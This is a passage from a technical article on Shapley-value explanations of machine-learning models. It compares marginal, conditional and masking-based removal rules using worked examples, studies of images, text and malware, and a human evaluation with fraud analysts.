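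Conditional removal loses its advantage when the input changes and the model stays the same. Lin and colleagues prove a second bound, which limits the change in the attributions to a multiple of the change in the input. For baseline and marginal removal, that multiple depends on L, the model's steepest slope. For conditional removal, it depends on L + 2BM instead, where B is the model's largest output and M measures how fast the distribution of the removed features shifts as the known ones change.

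For two bell-shaped features in standard units, M is 0 without correlation, about 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5, and about 5 at 0.99. When features are strongly correlated, a small change in the known one shifts the whole range of plausible values for the other. The guarantee for conditional removal is therefore weakest for near-duplicate features, which also cause marginal removal to create impossible inputs.

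### What an explanation reveals about the model

A person who receives an explanation may hope to learn how the model treats other cases. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines when this is possible. The definition starts from what the recipient already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. It then compares the set of such trees that give the same prediction as the model for the explained case with the subset that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less complex than the full set.

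Complexity here means the ability to fit noise. To measure it, n cases are drawn at random and each is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The Rademacher complexity is how closely the best function in the set can match these labels, averaged over many draws. If the explanation doesn't lower it, the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as before.

Günther and colleagues prove that exact marginal Shapley values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth when the features are continuous. These values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained case. With continuous features, the chance that another real case shares a value with it is zero. A deep enough tree can put each of n random cases in its own tiny box, give it any label, and still use the remaining boxes to produce the required attributions.

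The explanation becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has at most K levels and if n is large enough. Such a tree has at most 2^K boxes, and once all of them are used to fit the random cases, its average output can vary little. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so the explanation reveals that average and rules out some of the trees.

An explanation can be uninformative even without unlimited depth. In another of their examples, all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, where x₁ = x₂, and the model has a constant output in each cell of a known grid. The recipient already knows that the average output is zero. Marginal removal uses the outputs in cells off the diagonal, which contain no data, so changing those outputs can produce the required attributions without changing any prediction on real data. The parameter c worked the same way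 in the example with two identical features.

The theorem for deep trees is less of a problem in practice, because every tree that software trains has a limited depth. The favourable result therefore covers a single tree if the recipient knows the limit. However, the definition counts an explanation as informative even if it barely narrows down the possible models. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much an explanation reveals to future work.

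## Masked images and text

In a table, software can replace a removed value with one from another row. A patch from another photograph or a word from another text rarely fits its new surroundings, so most explanation software for images and text uses a blank instead, such as a black square or a filler word. This is baseline removal with an unusual baseline, and the blank can itself change the prediction.

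### What replaces a patch or a word

A feature of an image can be a single pixel, a square patch or an irregular region of similar pixels. To remove it, analysts paint it black, grey or a random colour, fill it with noise, or blur it. None of these methods is reliably neutral. *LibraGrad* (2024) points out that painting a dark patch black removes almost nothing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues could still roughly tell what some completely blurred photographs showed, so blurring leaves some of the information it is supposed to remove.

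Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Analysts either delete a token or replace it, for example with a mask token that marks a gap. *Beyond Surface Alignment* follows the common practice of using the padding token, which normally fills out short texts to a standard length.

Missingness bias is a form of structural bias in which the mask itself systematically shifts a model's predictions. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, the widely used image classifier ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. When they blacked out a random half of each image in a large set of photographs, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

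### From the mask to the Shapley values

Suppose a brain scan consists of two patches, one with a tumour and one with healthy tissue. For the complete scan, the model gives a 90% probability of a tumour. The healthy patch carries no information and half of all scans show a tumour, so the output without the tumour patch should be 50%. The table compares neutral removal with two ways black patches might distort the output.

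| | Neutral removal | Each black patch subtracts 20 points | Each black patch subtracts 20 points, and any black patch stops the model detecting the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| v(tumour) | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| v(healthy) | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| v(both) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Shapley value, tumour patch | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Shapley value, healthy patch | 0 | 20 | 40 |

With the simple 20-point shift, revealing the healthy patch raises the output only because it removes a black square. Both patches gain 20 points, so their order stays correct. The order is preserved under any shift that depends only on the number of masked patches, because the symmetry axiom then divides the false credit equally. In real images, the shift also depends on what the mask covers. A patch that was already black would get no false credit, so a black mask tends to favour bright patches over dark ones.

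If the black squares also stop the model detecting the tumour, the healthy patch gets as much credit as the tumour.

### Correcting the model's output

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report that a classifier correctly detected a brain tumour in a complete MRI scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Its predictions for other masked scans also drifted towards "healthy", even when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, uncovered.

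They measure the shift by comparing how often the model predicts each class:

missingness bias = Σ q_c ln( q_c / p_c )

Here p_c is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the same share for masked inputs. The result is zero if the shares are the same for every class. If the model predicts a tumour for 50% of complete scans but 10% of masked ones, the result is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

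This measure can indicate a bias where there is none. Suppose the model classes 70% of complete scans as healthy, and the software then hides every patch. The right output for every scan is a 30% probability of a tumour, so the predicted class is always "healthy" and the measure is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36. The measure can also miss errors, because it is zero if the model wrongly switches as many scans from "healthy" to "tumour" as from "tumour" to "healthy".

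Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores z:

corrected scores = Wz + b

They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the complete input as closely as possible. Because the shift grows with the amount of masking, they fit a separate correction for each fraction of masked features. The brain-scan model has four classes, so each correction has just 20 parameters.

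Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for three sets of images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B for two sets of exam questions, and boosted trees for three tables. The masks were black patches, a placeholder word and column means. These are the bias scores for one of the image datasets and one of the tables:

| Method | Images | Table |
|---|---|---|
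| No correction | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| The model's own way of skipping missing features | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Standard calibration methods | 0.165–0.202 | 0.102–0.108 |
| Retraining on masked inputs | at most 0.027 | about 0.006 |
| MCal | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

Retraining did best on the brain scans, with a score of 0.0007. Much of MCal's strength comes from fitting a separate correction for each amount of masking, since a single correction for all amounts usually did worse than retraining.

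SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model also scored better, meaning that the features they ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence when everything else was masked. But MCal is fitted to restore the original prediction on masked inputs, so this score could improve even if the rankings did not.

Such a correction can undo a shift in the output, but it cannot recover information that the output no longer contains. In the tumour example, if each black patch only subtracts 20 points, adding 20 points per black patch restores the correct values of 40 and 0. If the black patches also stop the model detecting the tumour, the output is 30% whether the one visible patch shows the tumour or healthy tissue. Any correction based only on the output and the amount of masking must treat those two cases alike, so the patches keep equal credit.

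Shapley values also require the model's output with every feature removed, but the image experiments masked at most 15 of every 16 patches. MCal needs the model's class scores, which some commercial language models do not provide.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Every position must hold a number, so the software must fill removed pixels with some value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 196, and turns each into a token that records its content and position. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. This works with any number of tokens, so the software can drop the tokens for removed patches.

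Jain and colleagues found that after they blacked out a quarter of an image, ResNet-50's predictions were mostly unrelated to it. When they dropped patches from a vision transformer's input instead, it still predicted the original class or a related one. Part of this improvement came from the type of network, since the transformer was much less biased than ResNet-50 even with black patches. Dropping the patches reduced the bias further.

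Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, made a similar comparison with eight partly masked photographs. Vision transformers with dropped patches classified all eight correctly, while ResNet-50 labelled a panda as a soccer ball and a hen as a spotlight. Eight examples are too few to establish an error rate, and the comparison changes both the network and the removal method.

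Kang and colleagues say that an input with dropped patches remains within the model's natural input space. Its format is valid, since a transformer accepts any number of tokens, but it may not resemble the training data, because an ordinary vision transformer learns from complete images. Their method makes only a small change, dropping one patch at a time, whereas a Shapley calculation drops about half of the patches on average.

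Dropping a patch also changes how the model processes the others. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a dropped token had a weight of a, the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a). Dropping a token with a weight of 1% barely changes the others, but dropping one with a weight of 60% multiplies them by 2.5. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) notes that the effect can be large when a masked token had received much of the attention. *LibraGrad* adds that the model may use some patches as scratch space for calculations. Dropping such a patch removes both the scratch space and the picture content, and the Shapley value does not separate the effects of these two losses.

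Two experiments give different impressions of how well vision transformers handle missing patches. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with half of the patches removed at random. Retraining greatly changed how the ResNet-50 responded to missing patches but hardly changed the transformer, which suggests that the transformer already handled them well. But when Sridhar and colleagues let a vision transformer skip the masked patches, the bias score fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. Some of the remaining 0.150 may be a legitimate response to missing evidence, which their measure also counts as bias. Still, the result suggests that dropping patches reduces the problem without fully returning the model to its training distribution.

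Accuracy can depend more on which patches are masked than on how many. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranked patches by a score that tends to be high for background. Masking more than half of the patches did not hurt accuracy when those patches had high scores, but masking 70%, starting with the lowest-scoring, cut accuracy by up to 60%. The paper also suggests that information about the main object spreads into background tokens inside the network.

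*Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) drops patches with less computation by removing their tokens partway through the network. This way, 1,000 random removals take about as much compute as 47 full runs of the model. But the tokens have already exchanged information by that point, so removing a patch's token may leave some of the patch's content in the others.

### Deleting or replacing words

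Deleting a word shifts the position of every later word and can change their meaning. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify table rows written as text, deletes whole entries because removing only the 5 from "Age: 50" could leave "Age: 0". *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that language models became less accurate after punctuation and common words like "the" were removed, even when GPT-4 had picked only those it judged safe to delete.

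*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) instead replaces words with a mask token and says that this avoids out-of-distribution artifacts. That is plausible for BERT, an older model trained to fill in masked words. Most current language models are trained to predict the next token, on text that normally contains no mask tokens. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) says that masking makes such models produce degenerate outputs. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides tokens from the attention layers, which keeps the other words in position but rescales the attention weights, as dropping a patch does.

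Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, measured how the choice of replacement words affects Shapley values. In one test, a BERT classifier correctly judged the film review "plot is fun but confusing" to be negative. Lu replaced removed words either with random words or with words that a language model considered likely in context. Both methods ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but often ranked "plot" and "but" incorrectly.

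A replacement that fits the context can itself strongly affect the classifier's prediction. The classifier gave "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability of being negative and "plot is fun but brief" only 3%. In this comparison, "plot" seems to lower the probability by 48 points, mostly because of how the classifier treats "practice".

Random replacement words gave better explanations than likely ones on three of five datasets. The likely words did better than before when Lu trained the model that chose them on text from the same datasets, so poor estimates of which words fit probably caused some of their disadvantage. The scoring also has a weakness, because it masks the top-ranked words with padding and measures how the prediction changes. Lu reports similar results when the scoring deletes the words instead.

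Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with replacement more directly in seven language models. They tested explanations based on attention and gradients, not Shapley values. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, then either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. An explanation's "win rate" is how often its tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size.

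In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. When only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, the score is 0.72 if the other words are deleted but 0.61 if they are replaced. A Shapley calculation would use these scores as v(S), so the removal rule changes this coalition's value by 0.11, while the total to be divided among the words is only 0.28.

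The gaps in win rate were mostly small, with a median of 1.7 percentage points on short texts. But in 5 of 28 comparisons of attention-based explanations, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require as positive evidence. In the most extreme case, a Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. The gradient-based explanation scored about 84% and 83%, so it looked slightly worse than the attention-based one with deletion but much better with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates, perhaps because deleting most of a long text damages it more.

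Random variation in a language model's answers adds a separate error. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some Shapley axioms can fail if the software samples a new answer for each coalition. A word with no effect can then get credit because two answers happened to differ.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid both deletion and special tokens. They remove a token by averaging over every token that could stand in its place, weighting each by how likely the model itself considers it given the rest of the prompt:

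Pr(response given the other tokens) = Σ Pr(response given the prompt with token t) × Pr(t given the other tokens)

This is conditional removal of a single token, using the language model's probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven prompts and eight small models. Extending it to Shapley values would be much harder, because the sum would have to cover every combination of possible replacements for the removed tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, removing two tokens gives 2.5 billion combinations, so in practice the software would have to sample them.

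## Marginal or conditional removal

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether an explanation should report marginal or conditional Shapley values, which can differ even when calculated exactly.

### One model under both rules

For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns its first feature and does not use the second. Suppose both features follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, and the input to explain is (2, 2). The model outputs 2 for this input and 0 on average, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 2.

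| Known features | v(S) under marginal removal | v(S) under conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The rules give different results only when x₂ alone is known. Marginal removal then draws x₁ from all rows, where it averages 0. Conditional removal draws x₁ from the rows with x₂ = 2, where it averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Under marginal removal, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so the attributions are (2, 0). Under conditional removal, x₂ adds 1.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.9. x₁ adds 2 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, which averages to 1.1, so the attributions are (1.1, 0.9).

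Now suppose that the two features are identical in every real row, and that a second model reads only x₂. The two models agree on every real row, and both return 2 for the case (2, 2). For that case, marginal removal gives (2, 0) for the model that reads x₁ and (0, 2) for the model that reads x₂. Conditional removal gives (1, 1) for both, because either feature alone determines the output. A programmer can therefore tell which column a model reads from the marginal values but not from the conditional ones.

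### The causal case for marginal removal

An input can be informative about a model's output without influencing it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an explanation should count only influence. On this view, marginal removal is correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation.

Their argument separates a person's real features from the values that someone enters into the program. In real life, a steady job may help a person to buy a home. In the program, changing the entry for "job" leaves the entry for "home" as it was. Judea Pearl's notation do(X_S = x_S) marks values that someone sets, as opposed to values that someone merely observes. Setting some entries leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so

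E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E f(x_S, X_R)

where Y is the model's output and X_R stands for the remaining entries, drawn without regard to x_S. The right side is the value function of marginal removal. In the opening example, observing that x₂ is 2 makes a high x₁ likely and raises the expected output to 1.8. Entering a 2 for x₂ does nothing to x₁, and the expected output stays at 0.

The argument requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, because a program's inputs always cause its output. It also explains why marginal removal draws whole rows rather than separate columns. Setting the known entries breaks their connection with the removed entries but leaves the removed entries connected with each other.

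Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and presented marginal averages as a substitute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal averages are right and the original definition is wrong. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates, and they cite Aas and colleagues as an example.

Sundararajan and Najmi have an example with larger numbers. The model returns y² and ignores x:

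| Share of cases | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Almost half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5 and the output for the case (5, 5) is 25, which leaves 22.5 points to divide between x and y. A case with x = 5 always has y = 5, so knowing either feature gives an expected output of 25. Conditional removal therefore gives each feature 11.25 points. Marginal removal gives all 22.5 points to y and none to x.

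The 11.25 points follow from the full distribution, so collecting more data would not reduce them. A defender of conditional removal can accept the number but deny that it is a mistake, since x = 5 does identify the rare case with a high output. However, as with the bank that ignored home ownership, a reader who sees only the number may wrongly think the model uses x.

The causal argument also has a weakness, because someone can enter impossible combinations of values. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, a person whose marital status is "never married" and whose relationship status is "husband". The model's output for such a combination may be an arbitrary result of its training.

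### The case for conditional removal

Aas and colleagues start from the purpose of v(S), which is to represent the prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. In the opening example, someone who knows that x₂ is 2 can guess 1.8 and typically be off by about 0.4. Marginal removal gives 0, as if x₂ carried no information.

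Frye and colleagues add that marginal values can conceal a model's dependence on sex. If other features reveal a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex entry in the model's formula with an expression built from those features. The new model makes the same predictions, but the marginal value for sex falls to zero because the formula no longer uses the sex entry.

One experiment used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. After the usual training, further training penalized any change in the network's output when the sex entry changed. The resulting network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Averaged over the data, the marginal Shapley value for sex was zero for the new network, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

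The zero correctly describes the new network, which hardly responds to the sex entry any more. But it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the network treats men and women alike, because entries such as "husband" still reveal a person's sex. A conditional value above zero does not establish discrimination either. If men in the data work longer hours, sex will also receive conditional credit in a model that uses only working hours.

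Another of their arguments concerns what an explanation can teach about the world. If a model's output equals the true probability of an outcome y, then averaging it over the removed features gives

v(S) = Σ p(x_R given x_S) × p(y given x_S, x_R) = p(y given x_S)

so the conditional value function is the true probability of the outcome given the known features. Frye and colleagues checked this with the survey data on drug use, where a random forest predicted from ten other drugs whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the conditional values of the single forest. For a less accurate model, conditional values would show what the features reveal about the model's predictions, including its mistakes.

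Frye and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on outliers whose correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A detector called an isolation forest found these outliers with perfect accuracy. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often.

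Sparse data cannot explain the difference, because Frye and colleagues drew the replacement values from the known distributions. Marginal removal often combined values near 0 from one row with values near 1 from another, and the detector treated the result as an outlier even when the five odd features were absent. Outlier detectors are an especially hard case for marginal removal because they react to the inconsistencies that mixing rows creates. But fraud and intrusion detection often rely on outlier detectors, and people who use them want to know which features were odd.

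### When the two rules disagree about the sign

Frye and colleagues also describe data in which one feature might be the severity of a disease, the other the intensity of treatment, and the outcome death. Severely ill patients get more treatment and die more often, although treatment slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. The following numbers, chosen for illustration, fit that description:

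| | Intensive treatment | Light treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 50% risk (40% of patients) | 60% risk (10% of patients) |
| Mild disease | 10% risk (10% of patients) | 20% risk (40% of patients) |

The average risk is 35%. A severely ill patient with intensive treatment has a risk of 50%, so there are 15 points to explain.

| Removal rule | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +20 | −5 |
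| Conditional | +12.5 | +2.5 |
| Causal, if severity determines treatment | +18.5 | −3.5 |

Marginal removal gives treatment a negative value because changing the entry from light to intensive lowers the model's output by 10 points. Conditional removal gives it a positive value, +2.5, because a patient with intensive treatment is probably severely ill. A doctor who read +2.5 as the effect of the treatment would draw a dangerous conclusion.

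Frye and colleagues use the example to argue against marginal removal. They average the Shapley values over all cases to find each feature's share of the model's accuracy, and with marginal removal the share for treatment is negative. That suggests that the feature makes the predictions worse, although knowing the treatment helps to predict who will die. They also found a large negative share in the abalone data, where the features are strongly correlated. This is a good objection to using marginal removal to explain predictive accuracy, but not to the −5, which is a correct measure of how the model responds to the treatment entry.

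*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes the method used in the last row of the table. The method also involves setting features, but it treats each change as made in the world and not just in the program's input. Setting the severity then changes the treatment doctors choose, but setting the treatment doesn't change the severity. A feature gets zero only if it has no effect on the prediction, either directly or through other features. Unlike Janzing and colleagues' argument, the method requires the analyst to know which features cause which.

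### Tests that assume their own answer

Each side also has experiments in which its own rule is more accurate. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and assumed that a feature's true contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. They tested 1,000 random models with three features and repeated the experiment with ten. They then took motion data recorded by smartphones, picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, again 1,000 times. Marginal values were closer to the assumed contributions throughout. But in a linear model, a contribution defined this way is the marginal Shapley value, so conditional removal would have been less accurate by this standard even with perfect estimates.

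Aas and colleagues measured the error of Shapley estimates against the exact conditional values. In one of their simulations, with ten skewed features, the average error was 1.18 for KernelSHAP and 0.20 for the best conditional estimator. Much of KernelSHAP's error arises because it estimates marginal values instead of conditional ones.

Real data can show how much the choice of removal rule changes an explanation, but not which rule is right. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, such as the average balance and its variability. They sorted the features into twelve groups and added up the Shapley values in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method lowered it most under KernelSHAP. They trust the conditional result because of their simulations, which assume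 that conditional values are the target.

### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the right removal rule depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal removal for explaining a particular model and conditional removal for learning about the process that generated the data, and they test one application of each.

One experiment used a logistic regression trained on Lending Club data to predict whether a borrower would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were then set to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were changed in the order of the marginal ranking than in the order of the conditional one.

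In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds of default by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value, so this result also follows from the arithmetic. The test still matches what a rejected applicant needs if the applicant can change one entry at a time, but someone who pays off a loan may change several entries at once.

For the second use, they took measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes, randomly chosen from 1,000, and adding noise. They predicted the response with a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The lasso may drop a gene that affects the response and keep one that doesn't, and marginal removal then gives the dropped gene no credit. Conditional removal shares credit among the correlated genes. Ranking genes by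 conditional removal recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal removal, however many top-ranked genes were counted.

But Chen and colleagues got about the same improvement with marginal removal by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the removal rule, at least if the model is linear.

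In their health-survey example, they used data on 25,535 Americans to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the features to explain. Marginal removal gave it no credit. Conditional removal gave it credit because it is correlated with the features the model uses, and the credit of those features fell.

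Conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, y gets 22.5 points if the explanation lists only y, and 11.25 if it also lists x. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because an auditor can add a sensitive feature that the developers excluded and check whether the predictions still follow it. They concede that simpler methods, such as calculating correlations, can also find features that stand in for the sensitive one.

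*ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for analysts who have a table of cases and predictions but cannot run the model. That table would be the same whether the model read x₁ or an identical feature x₂, so an explanation based on it can be true only to the data, not to the model.

Chen and colleagues think that marginal removal suits most uses of explanations, since most people want to understand the model itself. Researchers disagree on this. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal view as dominant in recent research and in the most widely used software. Olsen and Christensen, writing in the same month, call conditional values the standard. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which value function they compute, because a chart of Shapley values doesn't show which one was used.

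### Duplicates and proxies in malware detection

Malware detectors are a hard test for both rules. Many examine a Windows program without running it, using features such as how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look and which text strings the file contains. Compressing or encrypting the file changes all of these together. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, object to marginal removal because it combines parts of different files into files that could not exist, and they prove three results about conditional removal.

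The first concerns duplicates. Suppose that m features all encode the same hidden fact, such as the method of compression, and that the model reads only one of them. Each feature then gets

φ = ( f(x) − average output ) / m

Exact matching produced the same equal shares when every value was unique. The cause there was too little data, but here each feature really does determine all the others, so more data would not change the shares. If the opening example had ten identical features, the one the model uses would get 0.2 points and the nine unused ones would get 1.8 in total.

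The result on proxies covers features that are merely correlated. If the model reads only a feature B, and the explanation lists B and an unused feature R with the value r, then R gets

φ_R = ½ × ( average output when R = r − average output )

In the opening example this is ½ × (1.8 − 0) = 0.9.

The sign of that value depends on the dataset. If the correlation were −0.9 instead of 0.9, the same model and the same case (2, 2) would give x₂ a value of −0.9 and x₁ a value of 2.9. Likewise, a pattern of text strings that the detector does not use could seem to raise suspicion in one collection of files and lower it in another. Marginal values also depend on the dataset, because they are computed from averages over the background rows, but an unused feature always gets a value of zero.

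The proofs are correct, but whether they describe failures depends on what the explanation is for. Someone studying the data might want features with equal information to get equal credit. Adding up the credit within a group of duplicates, as Aas and colleagues did with correlated features, restores the full amount. But a security analyst who reads the chart as a list of the traits that triggered the alarm will be misled.

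Mohseni and colleagues present an experiment as confirmation of the result on duplicates. They added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, a public malware dataset, and compared the attributions before and after. When they copied 20 features once each, the originals' total attribution in a LightGBM detector, a boosted-tree model, fell from 4.08 to 2.061. This 49.5% drop is close to the predicted 50%.

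The experiment does not confirm the proof, for two reasons. The first is that Mohseni and colleagues probably retrained the detectors after adding the copies. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it explains the results by how the trees chose splits among the originals and the copies. Trees trained before the copies existed could not have split on them. If the detectors were retrained, some trees would have used the copies in place of the originals, and marginal removal would also have correctly moved credit to the copies.

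The description of the experiment also does not name the version of SHAP, and the proof applies only to conditional removal. The experiment appears to have used a different version, because exact conditional values must be equal for a feature and its copy, by symmetry, but the copies got 2.262 in total and the originals 2.061. In XGBoost, another type of boosted trees, some groups of features lost over 80% of their attribution while others gained. Conditional removal would have split the credit evenly in both detectors. Uneven splits would be expected if the choice between identical columns during training was arbitrary. The experiment is therefore better evidence that retraining can move credit among duplicates than that conditional removal dilutes it.

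### What the explanations did for human analysts

The dispute would matter less if one rule clearly helped people make better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from four public datasets (maternal health, credit, home loans and income) and one private dataset of card payments.

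Participants saw a model's risk score, the details of the case and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The software randomly assigned one of eight removal rules or no explanation, without telling participants which rule it had used.

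The table gives odds ratios, with standard errors for accuracy. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation, and for clarity it means the same odds as with the average explanation.

| Removal rule | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Baseline of means | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
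| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values from altered cases with a target prediction | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Values from rows with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No removal rule reliably made decisions more accurate. Product-of-marginals removal had the clearest explanations and the highest estimated effect on accuracy, but that estimate is within one standard error of no effect. Marginal removal had the lowest estimate even though participants found its explanations slightly clearer than average, so clarity was a poor guide to whether an explanation helped.

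The study could have missed moderate effects. For conditional removal, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.4. If participants were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval would be consistent with accuracy from about 67% to 81% with one. Explanations may also have had little opportunity to improve accuracy, because participants' accuracy depended heavily on how far off the model's score was.

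Confidence differed more between the rules. Conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the effect of marginal ones was too small to distinguish from zero. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this confidence could lead people to rely too much on the software. Confidence rose without a gain in accuracy, but the results do not show that it led people to accept more wrong scores.

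Participants saw approximate Shapley values. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the values that a slower calculation would give. On average, the network for marginal removal identified the same most important feature as the slower calculation in 80% of cases, and the network for conditional removal did so in only 63%. The slower conditional calculation was itself an estimate from 100 background rows, so the study provides little evidence about how people would respond to accurate conditional values.

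## Misleading explanations from exactly computed values

An analyst who knows the true distribution of the features and evaluates every coalition makes no estimation error. If the features are also independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same values. Even then, a Shapley explanation can assign the largest score to a feature that could not have changed the prediction on its own, and zero to the only feature that could.

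### Relevant and irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare exact Shapley values with a logic-based definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the explained case's values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it ends the guarantee. A feature is relevant if at least one minimal sufficient set contains it, and irrelevant otherwise.

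Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady job or owns a home, and an applicant has only the job. The job alone guarantees approval, so home ownership is irrelevant to this decision. But if all four combinations of job and home ownership are equally common, not owning a home gets a Shapley value of −12.5 percentage points. This is the average of its effect when the job is unknown, where it lowers the chance of approval from 75% to 50%, and its effect when the job is known, which is zero.

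An irrelevant feature also never belongs to a minimal set of features whose changes would reverse the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore argue that a feature should get a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

### A classifier with four features

One of their classifiers has four features, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 0 for three of the sixteen possible inputs (0000, 0011 and 0101) and 1 for the other thirteen. The input to explain is 0001, for which the output is 1.

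Each of the three exceptions differs from 0001 in exactly one of the last three digits. Fixing those three digits therefore guarantees a 1, while leaving any of them free allows an exception. The last three features form the only minimal sufficient set, so the first feature is irrelevant.

To find the first feature's Shapley value, we need the average output with and without it. The last three features play the same role here, so only the number of known ones matters:

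| Other features known | Average output, first feature unknown | Average output, first feature known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.25% | 62.5% | −18.75 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | −25 |
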